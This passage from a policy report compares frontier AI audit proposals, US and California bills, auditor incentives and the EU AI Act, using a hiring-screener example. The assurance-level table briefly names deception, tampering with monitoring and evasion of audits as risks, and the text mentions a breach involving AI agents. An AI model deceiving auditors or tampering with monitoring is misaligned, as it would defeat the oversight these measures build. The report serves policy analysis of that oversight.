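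- failures of information security, such as theft of weights or customers' data
- harmful effects of people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

For each of these, the auditor would compare what the company does with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The choice of standard matters because a company can easily comply with its own safety policy if that policy is vague.

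### Four levels of assurance

Because audits vary in depth, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The cost estimates come from the paper itself and are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Main methods | What may escape notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system remotely, read selected documents, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
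| 2, moderate | Months | Examine some model internals, repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
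| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how they treat dishonesty. At levels 1 and 2, an auditor may catch a company's mistakes but is unlikely to catch deliberate fraud. Level 4 should hold up even if a company with ample resources is trying to cheat, because Brundage and colleagues, who borrowed the idea from arms control, have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

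Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. In January 2026, the proposal's most optimistic dates were early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, if serious investment began soon. Some of the necessary tools exist only as prototypes. For instance, Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

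For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. That review uncovered a misunderstanding about how Anthropic had trained its model, so even this level can be worth the expense. But they concede that a level 1 audit reveals relatively little about the whole company and remains open to several kinds of abstraction error. A developer could therefore meet the recommended minimum without the company-wide audit that the proposal is named for.

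The levels also combine length, access and breadth, which do not always go together. A single number would poorly describe METR's Hugging Face investigation, for example, which involved a short visit and a narrow scope but far more detailed records than a level 1 auditor would normally receive.

Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might review governance once or twice a year, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring to notice changes in filters and settings. New York City's audits of hiring tools, by contrast, stay valid for a year even if the tool changes. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do.

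### Regulating companies instead of models

If risk arises from the company as a whole, legislators could write rules for companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, two of Brundage's co-authors, argued for this approach, known as entity-based regulation, in 2025. Whether a model-based rule applies depends on a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. An entity-based rule applies because of what a company is or does, and can cover its security, research and internal uses of AI whether or not they involve the model that attracted attention.

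Many proposals mix company-based and model-based rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, places duties on developers but uses a model threshold to choose them. It covers only companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Suppose one company trains a single model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, while another trains three models with 0.8 × 10^26 each. The second company has used more than twice as much computation in total, but on a plain reading the bill covers only the first. A threshold based on a company's total research spending would cover both, but it might miss a small company that uses an efficient method to build a dangerous model cheaply.

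Another bill shows how easily a rule about products can miss a company's internal work. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the breach, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

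### Laws, bills and promises

By the end of November 2026, several American laws and proposals gave auditors some part of a company to examine, though they did not all ask for the same judgement:

| Measure | What the outside auditor examines | Does a company have to be audited? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 | Internal controls, processes and systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law | No |
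| California's SB 813 | The safety and risk of AI systems and models | No |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Models and safety measures throughout training, development and deployment, against state standards | Yes, if the legislature adopts them |
| FRONTIER Act | Whether a developer's safety protocols keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | No, the accord is voluntary |

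Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September. They regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell this kind of audit in the state from January 2029 without registering, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. Companies may still want an audit because it can help reduce their legal liability.

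Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up the implementation of both laws. He told the responsible agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and to finish most of its work on the auditor register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked for advice on whether the largest developers should have auditors permanently on site.

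The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting four outside experts. It recommends that the state set baseline standards, and that licensed verification organisations turn these into tests and apply them continuously. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, these organisations would have enough access to the models to develop and run the tests, and would give regulators unredacted findings. That would be a large change from METR's reviews, in which the developer could usually redact the findings or veto publication.

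Some of the other recommendations are about the company more than its models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes proposed rules under which developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they can shut a model down. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. None of this is binding yet. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

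Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's existing laws by requiring large frontier developers to have annual audits from 2028. Federal law could still displace it. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have prevented states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting duties. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

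President Trump signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to set up internal controls, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check them, and report to an independent committee of its board. The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, how the auditor should test the controls, or whether anyone will publish the results. The accord also leaves open what the board committee must do if it learns of problems.

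Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Such evaluators might have noticed the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but would also have needed a way to get the test stopped.

Some members of Congress want reviews to focus mainly on the model instead of the company. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency test powerful models before release. A review would normally last 30 days, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is strong for weapons and cyber tests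 that depend on secret information, but a test before release would come too late for a model that causes harm while still in the laboratory.

### Whether a control exists, works or is good enough

The measures in the table require different kinds of judgement from auditors, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer has a written rule that a manager must review safety test results before each release. An auditor could check whether the rule exists, whether managers follow it, or whether the review would prevent a dangerous release. If the rule sets no score at which the manager must block the release, the company could follow it and still release a dangerous model.

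ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, mostly calls for the first two checks. A certificate shows that a company has a management system, with responsibilities, procedures and regular reviews, but it is not evidence that any particular model behaves well or is safe. It can still help a customer choose between two suppliers, since it is a bad sign if a supplier has no procedure for handling complaints.

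The White House accord has a similar limitation. Its outside auditor assesses whether controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are meant to do. A monitor designed to catch half of all serious misbehaviour would pass if it caught half. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the auditor to decide whether the company's protocols are good enough. That is much harder to judge, because there is no agreed way to measure the probability of a catastrophe. Two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

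### Paid auditors and credit-rating agencies

Who chooses an auditor matters more when the auditor's judgement is harder to check. *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by the policy analyst Keller Scholl, compares paid AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. The agencies had government approval, but a strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for a lax one were years away and too small to threaten its survival.

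Scholl criticizes a scheme from the non-profit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Under the scheme, the government licenses private verifiers and sets standards for outcomes. Developers can choose to join, and those that do pick a verifier and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. Scholl expects the verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price.

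Even honest auditors would not entirely solve this. Suppose each of five honest auditors has a 20% chance of passing a company that should fail, because the evidence is hard to interpret. If their mistakes are independent, and the company can approach them one after another and publish only a favourable result, it has a 67% chance of getting a pass.

In many markets, buyers limit the damage by insisting on strict inspections, since they don't want to buy, for example, a building that will burn down. Scholl argues that AI customers may have less reason to insist, because much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. Some customers might even prefer a lightly audited company, assuming it spends more on features. This is the strongest part of his case, because *Frontier AI Auditing* relies partly on customers, investors and insurers to reward companies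 that pass rigorous audits. Insurers are the most promising of the three, because they would have to pay for some of the damage, but they may refuse to cover a catastrophe.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger, citing the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A supervisory body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, but the company could still pay at levels 1 and 2, the only levels feasible today. Several of the co-authors also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, which gives them expertise but also an interest in demand for audits.

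California's report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. In the example above, assigning a single auditor would reduce the chance of a wrongful pass from 67% to 20%. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to produce better auditing methods. But the loss may be small, because developers are not looking for the most thorough method. The state could also give more work to auditors whose past reports turned out to be accurate, though it would take a long time to learn whether their reports on rare catastrophes were accurate.

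Companies and governments could also contribute to a common fund that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. An evaluator's income would then no longer depend directly on satisfying a company, but evaluators would still depend on companies for access. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relations with developers so that they can keep working with them. A fund would have changed little about METR's Hugging Face investigation, for which OpenAI provided access and free model use but no payment.

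A legal right of access would address this more directly, and California's report recommends one. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to give several evaluation groups the same access their own safety staff have. If several groups had access, a company would gain less by excluding one that had published an unwelcome finding.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. New York's hiring audits support him, because few employers have a legal reason to pay for more than the impact ratios. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, argues nearly the opposite, that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Both could be right about different laws. A law that specifies one calculation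 encourages companies to do only that, but superficial testing is less likely to be enough when the auditor can investigate anything suspicious.

Brundage and colleagues also considered leaving audits to governments. They decided that most governments would struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that using private auditors would avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. They want governments to set standards and discipline bad auditors instead. The British government's AISI is a partial counterexample to their doubts about government capacity, since it has tested several of the most advanced models before their release. However, it has mostly examined models and safeguards rather than whole companies.

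### Harms outside a company audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* does not cover companies that merely use or integrate someone else's model. An employer that uses a résumé screener and rejects women at twice the rate of men is therefore out of scope. So is the screener's vendor, unless it has significantly extended the model's abilities. None of the paper's four risk categories explicitly covers discrimination. An auditor might treat a model's bias as unintended behaviour, but would still have no access to the employer's cut-off or applicants.

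Brundage and colleagues accept that someone must also assess particular uses in high-risk settings. They add that an audit of a company using another developer's model is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model. This is reasonable for a claim about how a hospital's chatbot will behave in untested situations, but wrong for an impact ratio. If an employer's records are complete and show that women passed at half the rate of men, the finding is credible whether or not anyone has examined the model.

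The recent American proposals are narrower still. California's November report covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Its co-authors told CalMatters that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms later. This is plausible for tests of the model itself, because the same auditor could run a name-swap test with the same access, but less plausible for discrimination at an employer, where the auditor would need records from a different company.

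CDT warned in a September paper that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). AB 1405 could do more to address those harms because its register covers audits of compliance with state law in general, but it adds no requirement to carry out such audits.

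The proposal also leaves out developers that have fallen behind. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and concentrates on companies that keep their weights private. As the best models improve, a developer can drop out of scope even though its own model is as capable as before and could still, for example, help someone attack a poorly defended network. Brundage and colleagues reply that lessons from auditing the newest, least understood systems will help weaker developers later. Starting with those systems is reasonable, but it offers less protection against open-weight models, which were only months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests.

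Brundage and colleagues do not design their audits to detect harms that come from no single company's failure, such as people losing skills as they rely on AI, economic upheaval, or a society so dependent on AI that it cannot function during a power cut. They looked at the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that their four categories covered all of them except cases that did not involve frontier AI or did little damage. This is some evidence that the categories suit the incidents people report, but it is poor evidence about slow changes across society, which seldom appear in a list of incidents because they rarely happen on a particular day.

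## The EU AI Act's separate rules for models, systems and providers

Under most of the American measures, an auditor examines one kind of tool or one part of a company. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), better known as the AI Act, combines rules for AI systems, the models beneath them and the companies that make them. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages.

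Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act's current text, defines a deployer as an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. In the résumé example, the developer is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the screener, and the employer is the deployer.

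### Why hiring and credit scoring are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and the National Law Review notes that they include employment and credit assessment. The list covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud. According to the Act's preamble, hiring software can affect people's careers and perpetuate past discrimination, and a credit score can determine whether someone gets housing or electricity.

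A system on the list is exempt from the rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate how well they are likely to do a job. A résumé screener does this, so it would be high-risk whether an employer uses it to reject everyone who scores below 60 or only shows the score to a recruiter. New York City requires an audit only in the first case.

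### What the vendor has to check

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The vendor must:

- identify and reduce the system's risks
- use suitable data and examine it for bias
- write technical documentation
- make the system keep logs automatically
- give deployers usable instructions
- design the system so that people can oversee it
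- achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and security

For most uses on the list, including hiring and credit, the vendor assesses its own system. *Article 43* of the Act prescribes this procedure, called "internal control", for every category except biometrics. Under *Annex VI*, the vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

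According to the preamble, it was appropriate to limit outside assessment at first because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of these systems. That was a fair point in 2024, but certifiers will gain little experience with hiring software if no vendor has to use them. The vendor's own assessment may not even count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition, because Annex VI does not require the assessors to be separate from the team that built the screener.

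### Quality management and outside inspection

The Act regulates how the provider of a high-risk system works as an organisation mainly by requiring it to have a quality management system. This must include written procedures for designing and testing AI systems, managing data, handling changes and reporting serious incidents, and set out which managers and staff are responsible for each. An inspector might find that nobody at the vendor has the job of retesting the screener when the developer updates the model, which a test of the current screener would not reveal.

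Only in some cases does an outside inspector, called a notified body, take part. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess conformity. If a biometric system needs outside assessment, the notified body inspects both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It does the same for a product such as a medical device if the product's own safety law requires a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes the quality management inspection an explicit part of that procedure. It also confirms that putting high-risk AI into a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to choose outside assessment.

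The vendor of a résumé screener must run a quality management system but has no such inspection. This requirement partly fills a gap in the 2023 scheme by Mökander and colleagues, which left out vendors' management because there were too many vendors to audit. The Act can cover them all because each vendor inspects itself. Small vendors without partner or linked companies may comply with some elements of the quality management system in a simplified way.

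### Duties on general-purpose models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale, its developer must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These extra duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights under an open licence. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act.

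The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed it. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer may skip this evaluation if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get enough access, which may include the model's internal activations and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

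This is better access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. But the developer still chooses the evaluators and makes the first judgement on whether an exception applies. The Act itself requires evaluation but does not require an outsider to do it.

The Code also does little to ensure that anyone will test a model for hiring bias. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission, the EU's executive body, counts threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. However, the Code names only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers decide whether their models pose other systemic risks, such as discrimination.

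### What the Commission can demand from developers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order changes, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

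The Commission has much stronger powers in its own evaluations than METR had in its work. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the regulation, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission may request access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. It may ask for at least as much access as the developer's staff have, and may tell the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

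The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. When judging their independence, it considers any contract they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one, which removes the incentive for auditors to compete by being lenient that Scholl worried about. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

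The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content to provide them. Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 only to the second set, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

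The safety requests covered what access developers had given outside evaluators and what the developers had done about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. This information is useful because a developer can commission an excellent evaluation without acting on its findings. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

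### The résumé screener under the Act

Once all the rules apply, each company in the chain will have its own duties:

| Company | Main duties | Information it must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Document the model and, if it has systemic risk, evaluate and secure it | The model's capabilities and limits, to the vendor |
| Vendor | Meet the high-risk requirements, run a quality management system, assess and register the screener, monitor it after sale | Instructions and known limits, to the employer; serious incidents, to the authorities |
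| Employer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the screener, keep its logs, tell workers and applicants about it | Risks and serious incidents, to the vendor |

The vendor and the developer must also sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. The 2026 amendment lets authorities fine companies that fail to do this. The duty applies even to developers that publish their models under an open-source licence, although the makers of other free components are exempt. New York's auditors often found that suppliers would not hand over what they needed, a problem the agreement could solve. But the Act doesn't prescribe the agreement's contents in detail, and a small vendor may have little power to negotiate with a large developer.

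The employer has to measure almost nothing and does not have to calculate or publish an impact ratio. The amended Act allows deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias, but this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. A private employer that uses a résumé screener generally does not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it, although a lender that uses a credit-scoring system does.

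The cut-off's effect on the employer's actual applicants may again go unchecked. If the vendor's assessment covers cut-offs from 50 to 90, an employer that chooses 80 is using the screener as intended. The vendor may have tested several cut-offs on sample data, but it has not seen this employer's applicants, and the employer has no explicit duty to compare how many men and women pass.

### When a company becomes a provider

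A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk use. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For example, an employer that pastes job applications into a general chatbot and tells it to rank the candidates has turned the chatbot into a hiring system. The employer becomes the provider and has to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

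The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give reasonable technical access. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. If the terms of use include a sentence saying so, the employer could have all the duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

Different rules apply to changes to the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. A vendor that trains the model further on 50,000 résumés would use a tiny fraction of that, so it would remain the provider of the screener only.

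This threshold is easy to apply, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A small amount of training can introduce a strong bias or weaken a model's refusals. This matters less for the résumé screener, because the vendor is responsible for the finished system anyway. It matters more if a company modifies a model with computation below the threshold and passes it on for uses that are not high-risk. That company then has no duties as a model provider, and the original developer may never learn of the change.

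### Which rules apply now

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans begin on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
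| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |

*EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the bans took effect on schedule. As of December 2026, the developer of the model underlying a résumé screener already has duties that the Commission can enforce, while most of the vendor's and employer's duties do not begin for another year.

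The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A single sale before that date also exempts later copies of the same version. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore supply the same screener to a new employer in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but the amendment does not say so. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and to avoid improvements that would bring their product under the rules. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

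### Faults between the layers

A disparity can arise even if every company does roughly what its own rules require. For example, the developer might find no difference between groups when it tests the model on matched résumés with a plain prompt, and the vendor might find none when it tests the screener with an invented employer. The screener might still start to favour one group when a real employer enters a description of its company, as instructed. Karvonen and Marks saw a similar effect when they added a description of Meta to their prompts.

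A regulator could argue that the vendor should have tested realistic descriptions, since the Act requires data suited to the setting where people will use the system. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also treats a model's risks as dependent on its surroundings. It applies to models "and not AI systems", but it tells developers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. Developers do this only for systemic risks, though, and neither they nor the vendor can test every combination of model and software.

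The Act's first remedy is to make companies share information, which works best for faults that somebody already knows about. The documentation that a developer keeps for the authorities must cover its methods for detecting bias in the training data, where applicable, but the list of information for vendors does not mention bias. A careful vendor could ask for this information in the written agreement.

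Monitoring after sale is more likely to uncover an unknown fault. The vendor must collect and analyse evidence about how the screener performs in use, and the employer must report risks it notices. Unlawful discrimination can count as a "serious incident", which the vendor must report. But as in New York, finding discrimination depends on whether the employer has data on applicants' sex and ethnicity. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, only three months before vendors of hiring tools need such plans.

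If one company makes both the model and the screener, the AI Office supervises both, and can enter the company's premises, question staff and appoint outside auditors. If an independent vendor makes the screener, the AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority supervises the screener and the employer. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and national equality bodies can request documents through the national authority. Neither supervisor routinely tests the model and the screener together, so someone has to suspect that the combination is at fault.

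Complaints are divided in the same way. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about developers' duties on general-purpose models. Those go through a separate channel for companies that build on the models. A rejected applicant can therefore complain about the screener, but only the vendor can complain about the underlying model, and it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously through a third channel.

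The Act also excludes research, testing and development of a model that is not yet on the market. On a plain reading, this could exclude much of the Hugging Face breach, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her position is easier to defend for a model that the developer eventually sells than for one that it only ever uses in its own laboratory.
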